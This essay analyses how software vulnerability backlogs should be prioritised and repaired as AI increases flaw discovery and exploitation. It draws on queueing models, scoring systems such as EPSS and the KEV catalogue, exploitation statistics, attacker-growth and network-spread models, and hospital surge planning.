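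Researchers at FIRST compare all published flaws to heavy rain, and the flaws that attackers use or soon will to the much smaller amount of water that could flood a house, Help Net Security reports. FIRST expected the work of patching that smaller group to stay flat through 2026. Gamblin forecast that GitHub would publish 7,773 CVEs from May to December and that only 47 of them would need prompt action. For VulnCheck's own CVEs, the forecast was 22 out of 3,027. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) at Microsoft also found, in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, that attacks concentrate in a small subset of CVEs.

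### Urgent work first

Queueing theory supports fixing urgent flaws first, as long as the sorting is good. Suppose a team that can fix 10 flaws a week receives 20 a week, one of them truly urgent. Under strict priority, the team drops its current work when an urgent flaw arrives, so urgent flaws wait only behind other urgent flaws. The M/M/1 formula gives an average time from report to fix of 1/(10 − 1) = 0.11 weeks, or a little over half a working day. If the team finishes its current fix first, the average is 0.21 weeks, or about one day. The backlog still grows by 10 a week, as it would in any order, but nearly all of it is work that can wait.

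Fixing urgent flaws first only works if the team marks few reports as urgent. The table shows the average time to fix an urgent flaw under different sorting rules, before and after the number of reports doubles.

| Share of reports marked urgent | At 20 reports a week | At 40 reports a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 weeks | 0.13 weeks |
| 25% | 0.2 weeks | No stable level |
| 40% | 0.5 weeks | Urgent backlog grows by 6 a week |
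| 50% | No stable level | Urgent backlog grows by 10 a week |

A team that receives 20 reports a week and marks half of them urgent already has as many urgent reports as it can handle, but if it marked only a quarter urgent, it would have spare capacity until the surge came.

The cμ rule ranks flaws by c × μ, where c is the expected harm a flaw does per week while it waits, and μ is the speed of the repair, or one divided by the number of weeks it takes. Unlike sorting flaws into urgent and not urgent, this accounts for how long each fix takes. Suppose flaw A does 10 units of expected harm a week and takes a week to fix, while flaw B does 4 units a week and takes a fifth of a week. A scores 10 × 1 = 10 and B scores 4 × 5 = 20, so B goes first. Fixing B first delays A by 0.2 weeks, which adds 2 units of harm, while fixing A first delays B by a week, which adds 4. Swapping any two neighbours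 on the list that are in the wrong order by this rule reduces the total harm, so the total is lowest when flaws are fixed in order from highest cμ to lowest.

Here, c is roughly the chance that attackers use a software flaw in a given week times the damage they would do. A browser update that fixes hundreds of flaws with one restart can therefore come before a fix for a more serious database flaw that needs a month of testing. The rule assumes that c stays constant, but the danger from a flaw can rise suddenly when somebody publishes an exploit, so a team has to keep updating its ranking.

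### How defenders sort flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the oldest of the common methods, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit, what access an attacker needs first and how much damage would follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

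The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024). Empirical Security produces the scores, and FIRST publishes them. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version had only 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet. The second version, from 2022, was a machine-learning model with more than 1,000 variables.

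CISA's KEV catalogue, the list of flaws already used in attacks, had 1,587 entries on 1 May 2026. VulnCheck keeps a larger list of the same kind.

Finally, with SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a team answers a few questions to reach a decision, such as to act now or wait for the next regular update. CISA's June directive to federal agencies works in much the same way. Cornelißen lists its four questions: whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers could fully automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or full control. In the worst case, the three-day deadline applies and the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

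Researchers compare prioritization rules by coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 flaws, a rule that selects 520 flaws, including 12 of the 14, has 86% coverage and 2.3% efficiency. A rule that selects 30, including nine of the 14, has 64% coverage and 30% efficiency. If the 1,000 flaws arrive over 50 weeks, the team would have an average of 10.4 urgent flaws a week under the first rule, which is more than it can fix, and 0.6 under the second.

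Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which announced version 5 of EPSS for 15 June 2026. On data from 4 May, version 5 scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

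That description fits average precision, a standard measure that is roughly efficiency averaged over all levels of coverage. If so, the 0.025 is the share of scored flaws that attackers were using at the time, or about 8,000 of 318,000. A rule that selects more than half of all flaws would then have an efficiency below 5% even if it caught every exploited one. EPSS does much better than that, although its maker ran the test.

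The KEV catalogue has high efficiency but low coverage, the opposite of a broad CVSS rule. Its efficiency is close to 100% because CISA adds only flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to see what attackers try, and these machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. Garrity found only 12 of those 61 in CISA's catalogue.

Root Evidence (2026), a security company, compared about 4,920 exploited flaws with the usual signals and concluded that CVSS, EPSS and the availability of exploit code were all poor indicators of real attacks. This may not be a fair test of EPSS, which estimates the chance of attack in the next 30 days. A flaw that attackers used in 2015 and have since abandoned belongs on a list of exploited flaws, but it should have a low EPSS score. The finding on exploit code is more worrying, because the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization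 to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) had called exploit code one of the clearest signs that attackers would use a flaw widely.

### How stable is the exploited share?

The 495 flaws behind VulnCheck's 1.4% include old ones that attackers only recently started using, so the figure is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Counting only new flaws gives a lower figure. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. Root Evidence also reports 1.4%, but its figure is the share of all flaws ever published that attackers are known to have used.

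Counting every attack that security companies detect gives a higher figure. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, roughly 4% of all published flaws. Most of those must be old flaws under repeated attack, because far fewer than 12,000 are added to lists of exploited flaws in a whole year.

Changes in CVE numbering also affect the share of published flaws that are exploited. When GitHub gives CVE numbers to old entries, the share falls although nothing has become safer. This is largely why Zero Day Clock never divides the exploited count by the published count.

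The share of flaws that are exploited has changed a lot over time. From 2014 to 2023, the number of exploited flaws grew by 19.7% a year and the number of CVEs by 14.1%, according to VulnCheck, so the share rose by about half. It then fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.9% in early 2025 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026) and to 1.4% a year later. The security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) shows a rise over part of the same period, from under 0.1% in 2022 to 0.8% in 2025, among newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more. The 2022 figure is based on only seven exploited flaws, so some of that rise may come from better detection.

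Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays stable, defenders' load can grow. If attackers keep using 1.4% of flaws and the number of flaws doubles, defenders have twice as many exploited flaws to fix. FIRST's argument holds only if the number of exploited flaws stays level, and in early 2026 it nearly did. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, in line with 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026) found that severe disclosures in the second quarter doubled from a year earlier to 8,539, while newly exploited flaws held at about 40. By mid-November, however, Cornelißen put the number of exploited flaws at 1,363, the same 1.4% share of a much larger total. VulnCheck (2026) counted 884 in all of 2025.

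The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV flaws to patch in a year. Twice that would still be a small load, at fewer than three a month. Most exploited flaws are also used against only a small share of organisations. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of the exploited CVEs never appeared in attacks on more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% affected more than one in ten.

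But organisations were slow to fix even those publicly listed flaws, and fully fixed only about a quarter of them. If less urgent work had been the only obstacle, putting 16 flaws a year first should have let them fix each one within days. Some organisations presumably don't follow CISA's list, which binds only federal agencies. Others have to find every affected machine or wait for a chance to shut it down, however urgent the flaw is.

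### If exploits become cheap

Attackers use few flaws partly because an exploit takes effort to build. Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 of skilled work, and 14 flaws in 1,000 would earn an attacker more than that. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, attackers can profit from every flaw worth more than $5,000 to them. Nobody knows how many flaws that is, and it can't be worked out from the old share of 1.4%, which counts only flaws worth more than $50,000.

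Getting a working exploit is only part of an attacker's work, though. Attackers also have to find victims, avoid detection and make money from their access, and old exploits often work well enough. Root Evidence found that attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws, many of them years old, because attackers value reliability and scale over novelty. The company's September report found record numbers of CVEs but no matching rise in the rate of exploitation, according to 01net's *Root Evidence Finds the “Vulnpocalypse” Isn’t Showing Up in the Data*.

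Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, and considered this close to the rate for all flaws. A closer comparison is the 1% of 2025's flaws that attackers used, since both figures follow a fixed group of flaws. AI-found flaws may be slightly more attractive to attackers, but with only 14 cases, the difference could easily be chance. Garrity warns that attacks often come months or years after a flaw is published, so both the 1.3% and the falling share for 2026 could still rise.

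### Predicting attacks from past attacks

EPSS learns from earlier attacks, so it could fail if attackers change their habits. According to Greig, Google's analysts reported in September that AI was changing the types of flaws people find and how risky they typically are. EPSS version 5 scored 0.633 on data from early May, before most of the surge. In *Hay and Needles*, the best evidence since then, Empirical Security concludes that the number of exploited flaws has not kept pace with disclosures, and that the exploited ones are easier to spot than the number of disclosures suggests. That is encouraging, but this evidence, too, comes from the company that makes the scores.

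Rapid7 argues that the time defenders have to predict attacks has already collapsed. In 2024 it found 338 flaws that had an EPSS score of 0.7 or more and that attackers had not yet used, which gave defenders some warning. In 2025 it found only 65. Attackers may have moved faster, but the drop could also come from FIRST's switch to version 4 of EPSS in March 2025, because a new model can change how many flaws score above 0.7 even if attackers behave the same way.

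The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Pogorelec (2026) reports on newer Rapid7 data in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. If most attacks start that soon, a team that waits for a KEV listing before patching will often be too late.

AI has also made exploit code a less reliable signal. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, close to their total for all of 2025. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) says that fake AI-written exploits are common for prominent flaws, and that the team most often rejects a GitHub repository because it contains no exploit code at all. The problem isn't entirely new, since CIO Dive reported that much of the AI-generated exploit code from 2025 did not work. A model that counts every repository of fake exploit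 code as a warning will raise scores for the wrong flaws. For version 5 of EPSS, Empirical Security improved the part that recognises real exploit code, which should help.

Even if scores accurately predict the chance of attack, attackers will use some of the flaws that a team puts off. If 10,000 flaws each have a 0.5% chance of attack in the next 30 days, attackers will use about 50 of them. A team that fixes only flaws with a score above 10% will fix none of those 50. As a surge adds more low-scoring flaws, attackers will use more of the flaws that the team has put off.

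Gamblin's forecast has a related weakness. It depends on EPSS scores being accurate, because it counts a flaw as needing prompt action if the flaw is in CISA's catalogue or has an EPSS score above 10%. It also covers only GitHub and VulnCheck, which were assigning CVE numbers to many already known flaws. A forecast for Chrome or the Linux kernel might differ.

Flaws a team has put off can also become urgent later, as the 148 old flaws in VulnCheck's count did. The team that fixes ten flaws a week but receives 20 reports a week will have about 520 unfixed flaws after a year. If one in 1,000 of those becomes urgent each week, the team gets an extra urgent flaw about every two weeks, and its average time to complete urgent work rises only from 0.11 to 0.12 weeks. Putting flaws off therefore adds little delay to this team's urgent work, provided that it keeps checking the old flaws and notices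 when one becomes urgent before attackers exploit it.

### When sorting falls behind

Faghani models the possibility that people sort less well when they have too much to sort. Triage load, L, is the number of reports that arrive divided by the number that people can triage. The quality of triage is then

Q = 1 / (1 + γ × (L − 1)) when L is above 1, and 1 otherwise

where γ sets how badly an overload hurts. Faghani's measure of exposure is divided by Q. With γ = 1, a team that receives twice as many reports as it can triage has a Q of 0.5, which doubles its exposure. With γ = 0.2, the same overload gives a Q of 0.83 and raises exposure by only a fifth. Faghani chose the formula for its simplicity and had no data from which to estimate γ, so the model can't say how large the effect is in practice.

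Triage can fail in an overload even if nobody's judgement gets worse. The earlier project can triage 15 reports a week but receives 20, so after 12 weeks it has 60 unread reports. If it reads them in the order they arrive, an urgent report that arrives then waits four weeks before anybody learns that it is urgent. The 0.11 weeks from the priority formula start only after that.

This affects maintainers much more than the organisations that install their fixes. EPSS and the KEV catalogue cover flaws that are already public, and a computer can look up 10,000 scores as easily as ten. The maintainers of curl get reports of flaws that nobody has published or, as far as anyone knows, attacked. They can sort these by the severity the finder claims, but finders often rate flaws too high, as Mythos Preview did. The low share of flaws that attackers exploit is therefore a good reason for a company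 to install some fixes later, but it does little to help maintainers choose which report to read first.

Organisations rank flaws using data that others prepare, and NIST has stopped preparing some of it because of its own overload (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April, NIST has added details only to CVEs that are in CISA's KEV catalogue, affect software the federal government uses, or affect software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). Other new CVEs still appear in the National Vulnerability Database, but with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST moved the unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

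For these CVEs, NIST no longer routinely adds a severity score or a list of affected products. It has also stopped scoring any CVE that already has a severity score from the organisation that issued its number. The two scores for wolfSSL's forged-certificate flaw were almost the same, so omitting NIST's would have lost little, but a company that plays down a flaw in its own product is now less likely to be contradicted. NIST also used to re-analyse every entry that changed after it had added the details, but now does so only if it knows that the change matters.

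The missing product lists probably do the most harm, because many scanners use them to match flaws to an organisation's software. If the issuer hasn't supplied a list either, a scanner that relies on NIST's data can miss the flaw. Tools that read the catalogue also miss flaws that have no entry in it. On 5 October, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 CVE numbers that already appeared in public advisories but not in the catalogue.

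NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss high-impact CVEs, and users can email it for details on a particular one. This option mainly helps people who already suspect they have the flaw. A hospital or factory that runs specialised software outside the three groups has to get the information from the software's maker or pay a company that collects it.

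## The race between attackers and repair

A slow repair does harm only if attackers use the flaw in the meantime. Exposure is the time during which they can. It begins when an attacker has a working exploit and ends, on any one machine, when somebody installs the fix. Faghani calculates it as

exposure = repair time − time to exploit, or zero if the repair comes first

with both times counted from the same starting point. Suppose a company patches a flaw 40 days after its disclosure, and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI halves the attackers' time to 15 days, exposure rises to 25 days, and if the company then halves its own time as well, exposure falls to 5. Attackers who already need only two days gain just one more day by working twice as fast, on top of the 38 they had. Once exploits appear within days, almost all of the exposure is repair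 time.

### How soon attacks begin

Recent figures for time to exploit range from −7 to 80 days, mainly because they measure different things. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts from the release of the fix and averages over flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives averages of 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the negative figure to mean that attacks now routinely start before a fix exists.

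Defenders can still have time to patch some flaws when the average time from fix to attack is negative, because the average combines attacks before the fix (zero-days) with attacks after it (n-days). Of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant examined, 97 were zero-days. If attackers use seven flaws 20 days before the fix and three flaws 20 days after it, the average is −8 days, but customers still have 20 days to install three of the fixes. The average would also fall if attackers used more zero-days, even if they were no quicker to attack after a fix.

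VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE entry because that is often when defenders learn of a flaw (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). This choice can change how an attack is classified even when the fix and the CVE entry come out close together. wolfSSL, for example, published its CVE entry a day after its fix. An attack late on the day of the fix would have been an n-day attack by Mandiant's definition, but VulnCheck would have counted it among attacks on or before publication day.

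VulnCheck found that the median time to exploit fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Its measure includes old flaws newly under attack. The table uses Garrity's counts, halving those for 2025 to make the periods comparable.

| First known attack | Half of the 2025 total | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 128 | 116 |
| 1–31 days after | 40 | 75 |
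| 32–365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year after | 160 | 148 |
| All | 442 | 495 |

The share of flaws that attackers used by the end of the first month after publication hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell mostly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller part of the total. But the number of attacks that began 1–31 days after publication nearly doubled, while the number that began on or before publication day fell slightly. Patching within a week could have prevented some of the additional attacks.

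Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue. This interval is useful for judging how much warning the catalogue gives, but it can't be compared with the other two measures because it includes the time CISA takes to learn of an attack and add the entry.

### More attacks after the fix is out

Google's analysts also found a shift towards n-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google attributes the rise to attackers rapidly turning published flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in zero-days.

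The monthly averages support this less firmly than Google's wording suggests. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, so n-days account for about four of the seven extra flaws a month and zero-days for three. *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026) reports an earlier Google count of 90 zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month, which would make the split about even. N-days did grow much faster proportionally, to around two and a half times their old rate.

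Google's finding fits January to July better than it fits August. August had 22 zero-days, while the previous seven months averaged about nine and a half, not far above the 2025 average. The one-month increase could be chance.

The split between zero-days and n-days also does not show whether defenders failed to find a flaw or failed to fix it in time. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a fix was publicly available. If a researcher reports a flaw privately, the maintainers take two months to fix it, and an attacker starts using it in the second month, Google would count it as a zero-day even though defenders already knew about it. August's 22 zero-days may include both flaws that no defender had found and flaws that maintainers knew about but had not yet fixed.

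These totals also vary widely by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* listed 239 and put CISA's list at 82. Changes within one source are therefore more informative than comparisons between sources.

Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and public exploit code than to look for new flaws. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI tool built to turn patches into exploits. This makes Google's suggestion more plausible, but nobody has counted how many of the year's n-day attacks involved such tools.

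The number of attackers can also grow quickly once a flaw is public. In February, a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, became public. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days and five more within seven. In Qualys's data, about 60% of listed flaws were still open a week after organisations detected them. Edge devices and security appliances, which organisations often patch slowly, made up 14% of the flaws that Google counted as exploited in 2026.

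A campaign against PaperCut, a print-management product, was faster still. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a September SC Media report that an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws. The attacker broke into a first real target in under four hours, then compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Even patching within the three-day deadline that CISA sets for the most dangerous flaws would have been too late for the first victims.

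### A model in which attackers multiply

Under the exposure formula, a flaw open for 20 days counts as twice as bad as one open for ten. But if attackers keep arriving, the second ten days will be worse than the first. Cosandal and colleagues model this by following each flaw from the moment a programmer creates it. They divide its life into the time until defenders discover it, the time it waits in the repair queue and the time the repair takes. Attackers look for the flaw throughout, and those using it draw in others, as happens when exploit code circulates.

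The paper does not specify a unit of time. If the unit is a week, programmers in its baseline create 0.8 flaws a week (λ), and the team can repair one a week (μ). Defenders take an average of four weeks to find any given flaw (δ = 0.25 a week). The repair queue is the M/M/1 queue described earlier, so waiting and repair together take an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 weeks. A flaw therefore lasts nine weeks on average.

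On the other side, new attackers find each flaw independently at a rate of 0.4 a week (call it a), and every active attacker draws in others at 0.4 a week (r). Each active attacker uses the flaw at a rate of 0.25 a week (x) and then leaves. The attacking population therefore grows at a rate of g = r − x = 0.15 a week, on top of the independent arrivals. The expected number of exploits by the time a flaw is t weeks old is

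D(t) = (x × a / g) × ((e<sup>gt</sup> − 1)/g − t)

where one exploit means one use of the flaw by one attacker. In the baseline, a few old flaws attract most of the attacks.

| Age of the flaw | Flaws that last at least this long | Expected exploits by this age |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 41% | 7 |
| 18 weeks | 9% | 50 |
| 36 weeks | 0.3% | 956 |

Averaging over flaws of every lifetime gives

expected exploits per flaw = (x × a / g) × ((G − 1)/g − 1/(μ − λ) − 1/δ)

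where G = δ(μ − λ) / ((δ − g)(μ − λ − g)). In the baseline G is 10, so the result is 0.667 × (60 − 5 − 4) = 34. That is about five times the number for a flaw that lasts exactly the average time.

The formula holds only if the attackers' growth rate (g) is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws (δ) and the team's spare repair capacity (μ − λ). If either condition fails, the expected number of exploits is infinite. The baseline narrowly meets both conditions, with g = 0.15, δ = 0.25 and μ − λ = 0.20. If each attacker drew in others 5% faster, the formula would give 63 exploits per flaw instead of 34. If the team could instead repair 5% more flaws, the number would fall to 18, because at a utilisation of 0.8, 5% more capacity means 25% more spare capacity.

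### When both sides speed up

Cosandal and colleagues then suppose that AI lets attackers find flaws and draw in other attackers twice as fast, and lets defenders discover and repair flaws twice as fast. New flaws still appear at a rate of 0.8 a week, and each attacker still uses a flaw at a rate of 0.25 a week before leaving.

| | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth, g | 0.15 | 0.55 |
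| Discovery rate, δ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity, μ − λ | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite |

Doubling r from 0.4 to 0.8 nearly quadruples attacker growth, because attackers leave no faster than before. Similarly, spare repair capacity grows sixfold because arrivals stay at 0.8. Discovery only doubles, so it replaces repair as the tighter limit on the defenders, and attackers outgrow it. In the baseline, repair was the tighter limit.

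The expected number of exploits per flaw is infinite because very rare flaws escape discovery for a long time, but most flaws are safer than before. The average life of a flaw falls from nine weeks to under three, and a flaw that lasts the average time attracts one or two exploits instead of seven. About one flaw in 13,000 lasts 20 weeks, and by then it has an expected total of nearly 40,000 exploits. Among old flaws, each further week leaves only 61% as many open but multiplies the attackers on each one by 1.73. Since 0.61 × 1.73 is more than 1, each week of age adds more to the expected number of exploits than the week before. In the baseline the product is about 0.95, so the additions shrink and the total stays finite.

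A different division of effort would avoid the infinity altogether. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if the discovery rate and the repair rate must add up to a fixed budget b, with b greater than λ, the best split is

δ = (b − λ)/2 and μ = (b + λ)/2

which makes the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. In the doubled case the budget is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The best split puts 0.85 into discovery and 1.65 into repair, which leaves 0.85 of repair capacity spare. Both figures are above the attackers' 0.55, and the expected number of exploits drops from infinity to about four. In the baseline, where the two rates were already close, rebalancing only lowers it from 34 to 30.

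The proof works because splitting the budget evenly between discovery and repair makes a flaw less likely to survive past any given age. A flaw's exploits can only increase with age, so the result holds for any pattern of attacker growth that doesn't depend on how long the flaw lasts. The weak point is the assumption that a unit of discovery costs as much as a unit of repair. The repair rate is a whole team's output, while the discovery rate is the chance of finding one particular flaw in a week, so their costs may differ, and AI has made discovery much cheaper. If the costs do differ, an even split need not be best, though neglecting either stage would still let flaws survive longer.

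### What the infinity depends on

The expected number of exploits becomes infinite only if attackers keep multiplying without limit, but real attackers run out of vulnerable machines and lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest in a flaw fades, so that each attacker draws in fewer others as time passes, and the expected number of exploits is always finite. In one of their examples, each attacker initially draws in others at a rate of 0.5 a week, and that rate falls by about a tenth each week. The expected total can't exceed about 148 exploits per flaw, even if nobody ever repairs it. Long-lived flaws can still attract a disproportionate share of attacks in this version, but the risk doesn't suddenly become unlimited.

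The doubled case also depends on which rates stay fixed. Each attacker in the model uses a flaw once and leaves, so faster attackers leave sooner, which in some conditions reduces the total number of exploits. If AI also doubled the exploitation rate, the expected number would be about seven, compared with the original 34. The one-use assumption doesn't fit a ransomware gang that keeps using a good exploit against new victims.

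The model's fixed arrival rate of 0.8 a week is a more serious limitation when applying it to 2026. If arrivals also doubled, spare repair capacity would be 0.4 instead of 1.2. Attackers would then outgrow both discovery and repair, and repair would be the tighter limit. The conclusion that discovery becomes the bottleneck therefore depends partly on the assumption that arrivals stay the same when repair capacity grows.

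Cosandal and colleagues' averages also describe only the settled system, not the temporary surge while faster discovery shrinks the pool of undiscovered flaws. That pool averages only 3.2 flaws in the baseline. If defenders doubled discovery without doubling repair, arrivals would start at 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 a week, more than the team's capacity of one, and then fall back to 0.8. Real software may contain undiscovered flaws that have built up over years.

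The model also assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the team finishes the repair, with no separate installation stage, and that attackers learn nothing from the fix. The rise in n-days that Google reports happens between the publication of a fix and its installation, a period the model leaves out.

If AI doubles every rate, including arrivals and the speed of each attacker, the expected number of exploits per flaw returns to 34, because each flaw goes through the same history in half the time. Yun and colleagues get a similar result from a simpler model, in which a flaw disappears when somebody patches it or when an attacker first succeeds with it. Flaws arrive at a rate of 5 per unit of time, the team can patch 2.5, and attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open.

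When AI speeds up all three processes fourfold, the usual number of open flaws doesn't change, but successful exploits quadruple from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Attackers still exploit about 41% of flaws (2.06 of 5 before the speedup and 8.24 of 20 after). The increase in attacks would last only if programmers kept creating flaws four times as fast.

Yun and colleagues' exact numbers appear to be wrong. Flaws in the model are either patched or eventually exploited, so if five arrive and the team patches at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5. The paper gives 2.06. It also gives 13.23 exploits for a case in which AI speeds up arrivals and attacks fourfold but not patching. In that case, 20 flaws arrive and the team still patches at most 2.5, so the true figure must be at least 17.5. The qualitative finding still holds with the corrected numbers, because a fourfold speedup increases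 exploits sevenfold, from roughly 2.5 to 17.5. Attackers gain disproportionately because the team patches a smaller share of the flaws as more arrive.

### When one break-in leads to others

An attacker who gets into one machine can often reach others, for example through a shared administrator's password. Faghani models an organisation as a network of systems and asks when a break-in spreads faster than staff can contain it. Segmentation weakens the links in this network by restricting the connections between systems. A backlog of unrepaired flaws makes each system easier to enter from its neighbours. Faghani sets this susceptibility at 1 − e<sup>−ζB</sup>, where B is the number of open flaws on the system and ζ (0.55 in most of the simulations) determines how much each flaw raises the susceptibility.

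Suppose that every system links to ten others, and that an intruder would spread along each link at a rate of 0.1 a day if the neighbour were fully susceptible. Staff contain a break-in after two days on average, a rate of 0.5 a day. With one open flaw per system, susceptibility is 0.42, so the intrusion spreads at 10 × 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.42 a day, which is slower than containment, and it dies out. With two open flaws per system, it spreads at 0.67 a day and grows. If segmentation then weakens every link by 60%, the spread rate can't exceed 0.4 a day however large the backlog, so break-ins always die out.

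Real networks are less regular than this. Faghani therefore replaces the simple product with the spectral radius, ρ(M), of a matrix M that holds the strength of every link after segmentation and susceptibility. The spectral radius is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies a small intrusion. Break-ins die out if

κ × ρ(M) < containment rate

where κ scales the speed of spread across all links. A larger backlog can only raise ρ(M), so it reduces how connected the network can safely be. The condition treats the backlog as constant while an intrusion spreads, which is reasonable when break-ins take days and backlogs change over months.

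Faghani then simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps. In the simulation, programmers introduced flaws, AI found them, teams repaired them up to their capacity, and overloaded triage made the remaining exposure worse. The main comparison used a network in which a few hubs had many links, with AI finding flaws at eight times the normal speed. Faghani tested doubling every team's repair capacity, cutting the strength of every link by 60%, and doing both, with 32 runs of each.

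| Measure | Backlog per system | Risk at the end | Steps until 20% was compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.828 | 1.8 |
| Doubled repair | 0.33 | 0.657 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.623 | 2.4 |

Risk here is the share of the network that attackers have compromised, with important systems counting for more. Doubling repair lowered risk much more than segmentation did, and adding segmentation to doubled repair helped only slightly. Another of Faghani's metrics, apparently the share of systems in the largest compromised cluster, was 0.838 with neither defense, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with doubled repair. The margins of error are about 0.01, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

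In Faghani's results for a network with hubs, faster repair worked better than segmentation, although the abstract emphasises that segmentation can work better in such networks. This is probably because attackers in the simulation could break into many systems directly, and did so almost at once. Whatever the defenders did, attackers compromised a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within the first three of 70 steps. Segmentation can't protect a system that attackers enter from outside, while repairing flaws makes a system harder to enter both from outside and from elsewhere in the network. Segmentation should do better in an organisation where only a few systems face the internet.

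The simulation is also a poor test of the threshold. The threshold assumes that staff contain break-ins, but in Faghani's update formula for the simulation, a system's chance of being compromised can only rise, so any intrusion keeps spreading and segmentation only slows it. Faghani cautions that the inputs are invented and the results are qualitative. An organisation also can't use the results to decide what to buy first, because doubling every team's repair capacity could cost far more than weakening links by 60%.

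## Adding people and emergency working methods

Doubling repair capacity is harder for a real team than in a simulation, where it means changing one number. The team has to find more people, teach them the code and make sure they don't break it, usually while new reports keep arriving. Hospitals face a similar problem after a disaster and prepare for it by planning surge capacity, which is extra capacity they can use for a limited time in an emergency.

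### How hospitals plan for a surge

Planners usually divide surge capacity into staff, supplies, space and systems. Each has a rough counterpart in software repair.

| Part | In a hospital | In software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Doctors and nurses | People who triage reports and write, review or install fixes |
| Supplies | Drugs and ventilators | Test machines and computing time |
| Space | Beds and operating theatres | Hours when a system can safely stop for an update |
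| Systems | Rules for who decides and who gets treated first | Rules for who may approve a change and what can wait |

Hick, Barbera and Kelen (2009), in *Refining Surge Capacity*, distinguish three levels of response by how much patient care suffers. At the conventional level, a hospital works harder in its usual way. Kearns, Cairns and Cairns (2014), in *Surge Capacity and Capability*, compare this to a busy day, with staff staying on after their shifts and some beds in the hall. At the contingency level, the hospital uses unusual means, such as turning conference rooms into wards and having dermatologists treat the injured, but patients still get roughly normal care. At the crisis level, care falls below the normal standard because nothing better is possible, and doctors may have to decide who gets a ventilator.

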